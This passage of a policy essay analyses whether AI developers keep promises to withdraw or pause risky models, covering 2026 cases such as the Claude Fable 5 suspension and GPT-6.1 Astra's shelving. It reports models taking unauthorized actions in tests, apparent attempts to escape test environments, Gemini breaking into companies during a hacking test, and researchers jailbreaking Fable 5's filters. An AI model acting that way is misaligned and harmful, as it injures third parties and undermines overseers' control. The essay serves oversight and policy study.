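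It may often be lower than 0.6. If the competitor's model really is twice as helpful to attackers, and anyone can use it, well-informed attackers have probably switched already. Those still using the invented company's model may not know about the difference. Some would start looking for an alternative once they lost access, and they might learn what to look for from news of the withdrawal. But people who haven't discovered the difference so far are less likely than others to discover it now.

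The company can also try to lower *k* by warning the competitor how attackers got past the filters. If the competitor then improves its own filters enough to reduce *k* from 2 to 1.5, withdrawal changes from harmful to slightly helpful. The warning would be worth giving even if the company kept its model on sale.

If no competitor's model can do the coaching, all of the risk comes from the invented company's model, and withdrawing that model removes it. The company's lead won't last, and a competitor may catch up within months. But until then, a developer with the most capable model can't use the marginal risk argument, and the developers that publish detailed safety policies often have the most capable models.

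Anthropic plans to keep its weapons filters whatever other companies do, even though an attacker blocked by a filter can try a competitor's model. If that possibility were a good enough reason to keep a dangerous model on sale, it would also count against the filters. The main difference is that a filter inconveniences a few biologists, while withdrawing a model could cost a billion dollars. A company can legitimately consider that cost, but it shouldn't present it as an estimate of risk.

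### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included a competition clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with a High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

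These conditions demand more than showing that a competitor is worse, mainly because of the one about overall risk. Suppose 100 dangerous users each have a 1 percent chance of succeeding with OpenAI's model and would have a 2 percent chance with the competitor's. OpenAI could weaken its filters until the chance was 1.9 percent and still be the more protective company, but the expected number of successes would nearly double. The change would be acceptable only if most of those users would otherwise have gone to the competitor.

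But OpenAI makes that judgment itself. If several developers adopted the same clause and judged generously, each could lower its safeguards to just above the worst developer's. The least careful company would then set the standard for everyone, which is the outcome Anthropic warns about. Public acknowledgement helps because governments and customers at least learn when the decline has begun.

The clause is about weakening safeguards, but a company could also use it to justify keeping a model on sale after its safeguards had failed. If the model's filters no longer met the company's standard, the company could lower the standard and say that a competitor had forced it to. Anthropic's current approach avoids this problem by not tying a released model to a fixed standard.

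### Promises that depend on competitors

A company could instead promise to withdraw its model if its competitors withdraw theirs. In the example, if the competitor also withdrew its model, *k* would fall to zero, and withdrawal would remove the risk even if every attacker had been ready to switch. Neither company would lose customers to the other, except perhaps because their replacement models differed. But if each company waits for the other to act first, neither will withdraw its model.

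Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme that avoids this. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work. The other developers then learn of the result and pause related work too. They study the danger, take precautions, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

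Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement with each other. They could all use one auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or governments could require the tests and the pauses by law. The voluntary version has the weakness described in section 6.2, since a developer can ignore the pressure. A shared auditor would be better, because no company would have to trust what a competitor said about its own model.

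Their scheme may also break competition law because it requires competitors to agree to stop work together, which Alaga and Schuett identified as a particular obstacle. An agreement to take popular products off the market at the same time would look even more suspicious to a regulator. A legal requirement would largely avoid this problem because companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

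Appendix A is much weaker than this scheme. Anthropic promises to match competitors that already have strong protections, but it doesn't offer to withdraw a model if they do the same. Its competitors also wouldn't have to do anything if Anthropic's model failed a test. A promise to withdraw the model within two weeks if OpenAI and Google withdraw theirs would give those companies an offer to accept or refuse.

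Amodei proposed more cooperation in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would admit independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI development. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI later made the same commitment. The other proposals depend on other companies and governments.

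In November Amodei added an outline for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This statement has no threshold or procedure attached, so it is a weaker commitment than section 6.2 was. Thezvi doubts that the company would notice in time and then act.

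The evaluators could also matter for models that customers already have, though neither the September plan nor *Coordinated Pausing* was mainly about those. If an evaluator had been working at the invented company in July, someone outside the chain of command would have known about the biologists' discovery four weeks before the chief executive acted on it. The evaluators' usefulness depends on how much they see and whether they may speak about it. Thezvi reports that developers are already giving them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

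OpenAI also thinks companies shouldn't settle these matters alone. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it argued that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms". That is a reasonable long-term aim, but until governments set those rules, a company can cite their absence as a reason to wait, just as it can cite its competitors.

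Anthropic's main worry about a joint slowdown is that somebody would cheat. It said in June that every laboratory would have to be able to check that the others had stopped, and that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Withdrawal from public sale is much easier to check. Anyone with an account can ask for the model and see whether it answers, and a software firm can compare the answers with last month's. If a company kept selling the model to millions of people, its competitors would find out the same day. But it could still serve the model secretly to a few large customers or its own staff, and outsiders would need inspectors to detect that.

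## What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic doesn't appear to have used section 6.2 during the sixteen months it was in force, and no other developer is known to have withdrawn a model because its safety policy required it. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed, restricted or suspended several models, and in one case customers lost access to a model they were already using.

The closest events in 2025 are less useful as evidence because neither involved withdrawing a dangerous model from users. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards before launch.

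### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government placed both under export controls, which took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

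Governments normally use export controls to keep technology away from foreigners, not to recall unsafe products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of such controls on frontier models. Anthropic withdrew access for everyone only because it couldn't check users' nationality. If it had been able to, Americans could presumably have kept using a model whose safeguards worried their own government.

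The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. If the result is right, the researchers got past the safeguards but did not reach the abilities the safeguards were meant to restrict.

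Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* quotes the company's statement that a "narrow potential jailbreak" shouldn't be a reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic added that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop essentially all new frontier models. This criticism seems fair, since probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks. But the objection also leaves little doubt that Anthropic would otherwise have kept selling the model while it repaired the filter.

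Section 6.2 wouldn't have led to a withdrawal either, even if Anthropic had kept it, because it had no threshold for cyberattacks and let the company try interim measures first. The government instead required withdrawal first, so the model went off sale the same day and Anthropic built the better filter while customers waited.

Those customers could still use Anthropic's other models, because the order covered only two. One of the models still available, Opus 4.8, was already answering the requests that Fable 5's filters flagged. Anthropic named no official replacement, and customers had little need for one, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and nearly everyone had been using an older model the week before. Far more products would have depended on a model that had been on sale for four months, like the one in the invented case. The Fable 5 case therefore shows that a company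 can switch off a very widely available model within a day, but it is much weaker evidence of how customers would cope.

The suspension also extended to the cloud companies that sell Anthropic's models, although section 6.2 did not mention them. Anthropic later restored the model on its own services first and said it would re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

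### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations. This resembled O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion to keep approved customers connected. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, after a 19-day outage.

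Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passed the flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that description applied to the old safeguards too, the model was already well protected when the government recalled it.

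Security commitments were a condition, as were better filters. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to the commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

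An outside body with power over the company and no stake in its sales decided when the model went off sale and when it came back. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no such decision-maker. But the trigger was no clearer than Anthropic's had been. The company pointed out afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. A developer that wanted to avoid the next order would have had trouble working out how.

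When Fable 5 returned, its new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests, and most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* reported that a group called BridgeMind reran its coding tests and saw the debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9, which the group blamed on constant switching to Opus 4.8. Nobody had independently verified those figures. If they are roughly right, some programmers who thought the withdrawal was over were still mostly using the replacement.

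The episode did lead Anthropic to work on a problem that section 6.2 had left open, which is how to tell when a safeguard has failed badly enough to matter. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
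- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

The Amazon researchers' technique would score low on the first of these, provided that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic didn't propose using the scale as a trigger for withdrawal, though it could serve as one. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cause devastating damage to power grids, the company promised to start "deploying preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Switching the model off might count as a mitigation, but Anthropic didn't commit to it. Four months earlier, it had dropped its promise to withdraw models, and it didn't restore that promise after going through a withdrawal.

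### OpenAI's pauses and restrictions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the internal deployment of a long-horizon model, one that can work on a task for a long time without help. The pause affected the company's own staff and systems, so no customer needed a replacement. The case is still relevant because promises to withdraw a model are hardest to apply to internal use, and OpenAI accepted an interruption to its own work.

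OpenAI later automated some decisions of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company's new monitoring tools should alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic built a similar system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

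OpenAI's tool has the kind of deadline that section 6.2 lacked, and it works even if the chief executive is unavailable. But OpenAI still decides what counts as worrying and when a concern is resolved. A similar rule for released models would be a much bigger commitment, because a company loses far more by taking a product away from customers than by interrupting a model's activity internally.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra before launch, so no user lost anything they already had. Axios reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities, because it had reached the Critical level in that area. Everyone else would get a more limited version. The restrictions probably protected people, and they cost OpenAI some sales.

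OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level, so it was deciding what would be sufficient at about the same time as it was deciding to launch. This shows how much a threshold depends on what the company has agreed to do when a model reaches it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models to selected partners first and had paused some training, "but neither is stopping".

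On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned the public release for October, so the decision stopped a launch and customers kept the models they had. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour.

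This is the best evidence among OpenAI's decisions that the company is willing to hold back a model. It gave up an upgrade it had already planned to sell, in a year when its competitors were releasing models every few weeks. The researchers' role also suggests that staff can sometimes bring about restraint even when no written rule clearly requires it. OpenAI's rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high might have applied, but the talk of balancing sounds more like a judgment about this particular model than the application of a fixed limit.

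OpenAI seems to have released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. The evidence is a headline of 17 November on the Swedish news site Techkoll, which doesn't show the safety grounds for the launch. OpenAI may have trained the new model to stay within its authority, or added enough monitoring to tolerate a model that sometimes doesn't. OpenAI was still writing the rules for its most capable models when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders had no finished standard for comparing the two.

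### Anthropic tells investors about a threshold

Anthropic made its November 2026 statement about the automated research threshold in the documents for its stock market listing. The wording apparently became firmer before the filing that Zinner quoted. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that an earlier version read "may imminently meet" and the later one "has met". An AI wrote that article, with a human editor, and took the comparison from an organisation called CASRAI, so the earlier wording is less well established than the later wording.

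A prospectus is an unusual place to disclose that a company has crossed one of its own safety thresholds, but investors can sue over false statements in it. This gave Anthropic a reason to be accurate that its safety policy alone did not.

The listing also changed the company's incentives. Williams and Freund reported that the old policy had discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold. By November, reaching the threshold did not require the company to withdraw anything, and investors might well like to hear that its AI was speeding up its research. Max Tegmark, a critic who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage, according to Techkoll. A company that once had reasons to declare a threshold too late may now have reasons to declare it too early, and either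 would make the threshold less reliable as a safety trigger.

### Anthropic's delays in November

Anthropic had already slowed some of its work earlier in the year. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune, and it later paused some training after its models took unauthorized actions during tests. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, Axios reported. The company set the criteria itself, but they at least gave it a condition for ending the reassignments.

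On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced two further delays. One postponed pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend and value). He could extend this delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

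In the other delay, which is closer to this subject, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause covers some frontier models and lasts until the company gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also says some launches were postponed, because the safeguards weren't strong enough.

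Section 6.2 dealt with the same problem, a model too capable for its filters, but it applied to models already in use, while the November pause applied only to unreleased ones. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the latter only to vetted organisations, on 9 November, and customers kept access to both. The difference may be justified, since the models Anthropic held back could be considerably more capable. But if the company had concluded by 30 November that its filters weren't good enough for its next models, an outsider could reasonably ask whether they were good enough for the two it had released three weeks earlier. Section 6.2 would have required Anthropic to answer that question if either model had crossed the weapons threshold, whereas the newer policy lets it wait until the next risk report.

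Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable, although safety work may go ahead. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. An evaluator, at least one inside the company, can check a fixed period more easily than a delay that lasts until the company is satisfied. But Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, an objection Tech Trenches raises in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

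### Did Anthropic invoke Appendix A?

Anthropic's filing about the research threshold arguably met half the conditions of the first scenario in Appendix A, in which the company promises to delay. According to Techkoll, the Financial Times reported just before the listing that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. These events suggest that Appendix A caused the delays announced twelve days after that report.

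Anthropic's policy probably didn't require these measures, since Amodei called them "voluntary and unilateral". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says he presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments. The facts he gave also don't fit the clear lead that the first scenario requires. In the same essay, he argued that six weeks was a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company may have activated only the duties that follow from meeting the policy's research threshold, such as explaining the risk in its reports.

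Amodei's proposed legislation is closer to the old promise than his company's policy is. He wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency would set those thresholds, and regulators could stop releases, training runs or internal use. This would provide the outside decision-maker and the penalty that section 6.2 lacked. The word "deployment" leaves some doubt about whether the law would cover models already on sale, as it did in the Seoul commitments. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

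### What the delays cost and who can check them

Amodei described the delays as costly, but investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed 15.9 percent higher. It's hard to know how much of the rise was due to the essay because, as Tech Trenches points out, MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy. Still, a listed company can evidently delay a model for safety without its share price collapsing. Investors might react less well to the withdrawal of a product, because it reduces this quarter's revenue and a delay in pretraining doesn't.

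Nobody outside Anthropic could easily confirm the training delay. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts. The best corroboration is again the prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors on 26 October, a month before the essay, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. This makes it unlikely that Amodei invented the delay for the essay, but it doesn't establish whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November. The suspension of Fable 5, by contrast, was obvious to anyone who tried to use the model.

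Six weeks is also short compared with Anthropic's delay earlier in the year. Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

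### Willingness to act and a binding promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both put safety before a launch more than once in 2026, and gave something up to do so. These decisions show that developers will sometimes put safety first, but they are much weaker evidence that either company would keep a promise to withdraw a popular model. A promise matters when it makes a company do something it no longer wants to do, and in the voluntary cases each company did what its leaders thought best at the time.

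Withdrawing a model that sells well is stronger evidence that a developer keeps its promises than delaying a launch, as some invented figures show. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer would keep a promise to withdraw a profitable model. A developer that would keep the promise delays a risky launch 90 percent of the time. One that wouldn't still delays it 60 percent of the time, because a delay does it fairly little harm and brings good publicity. After seeing one delay, the outsider should raise the chance to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. Now suppose the outsider instead sees the developer withdraw a model that has sold well for months. A promise-keeper would do this 90 percent of the time, but a promise-breaker might do it only 10 percent of the time, so the chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 percent. In none of the 2026 cases did a developer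 withdraw a model that had sold well for months.

We can't conclude much from the absence of any withdrawal under section 6.2 either. Perhaps no released model ever crossed the weapons threshold with inadequate filters. But the gap in Anthropic's classifiers opened while the clause was in force, and Anthropic couldn't act on it because it hadn't noticed it.

Outsiders also hear mostly about the cases that companies choose to disclose. In one case on KTVU's list, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. Google didn't disclose this until September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Until then, outsiders couldn't have judged whether Google should have held anything back.

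The Fable 5 case is different because Anthropic withdrew the model unwillingly, under a legal order. Five months later, the company raised $81 billion in the largest share listing on record. This weakens the argument that withdrawing a leading model is too damaging for any developer to consider, although a 19-day suspension of a model released three days earlier is about the mildest form of withdrawal.

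### The cases compared

| Case | Was the model in use? | What prompted the action? | What did people lose or not get? | Was there a replacement? | How long did it last? | Did a written commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes, for three days | A US order, after Amazon researchers got past the filters | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic named none, but its older models stayed on sale. | 19 days for Fable 5 | No. The government required it. |
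| OpenAI's long-horizon model, July 2026 | Only inside OpenAI | Unclear | Internal use | Customers didn't need one. | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No | The model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. | Its full hacking abilities, except for a small group | Customers got a more limited version. | No fixed end | Partly. OpenAI's policy has a Critical level but hadn't specified the safeguards. |
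| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behaviour | The planned public release | Customers kept the existing models. | Seven weeks until the reported launch of GPT-6.2 Astra | Possibly, under OpenAI's rule against deploying a model whose risk is too high |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No. Pretraining hadn't started. | A precaution, with no incident behind it | An earlier start to pretraining | Customers didn't need one. | At least six weeks | Probably not. Amodei called it voluntary. |
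| Anthropic's new general releases, November 2026 | No | Safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. | New advanced models | Customers kept the existing models. | Until the safeguards improve | Probably not, for the same reason |
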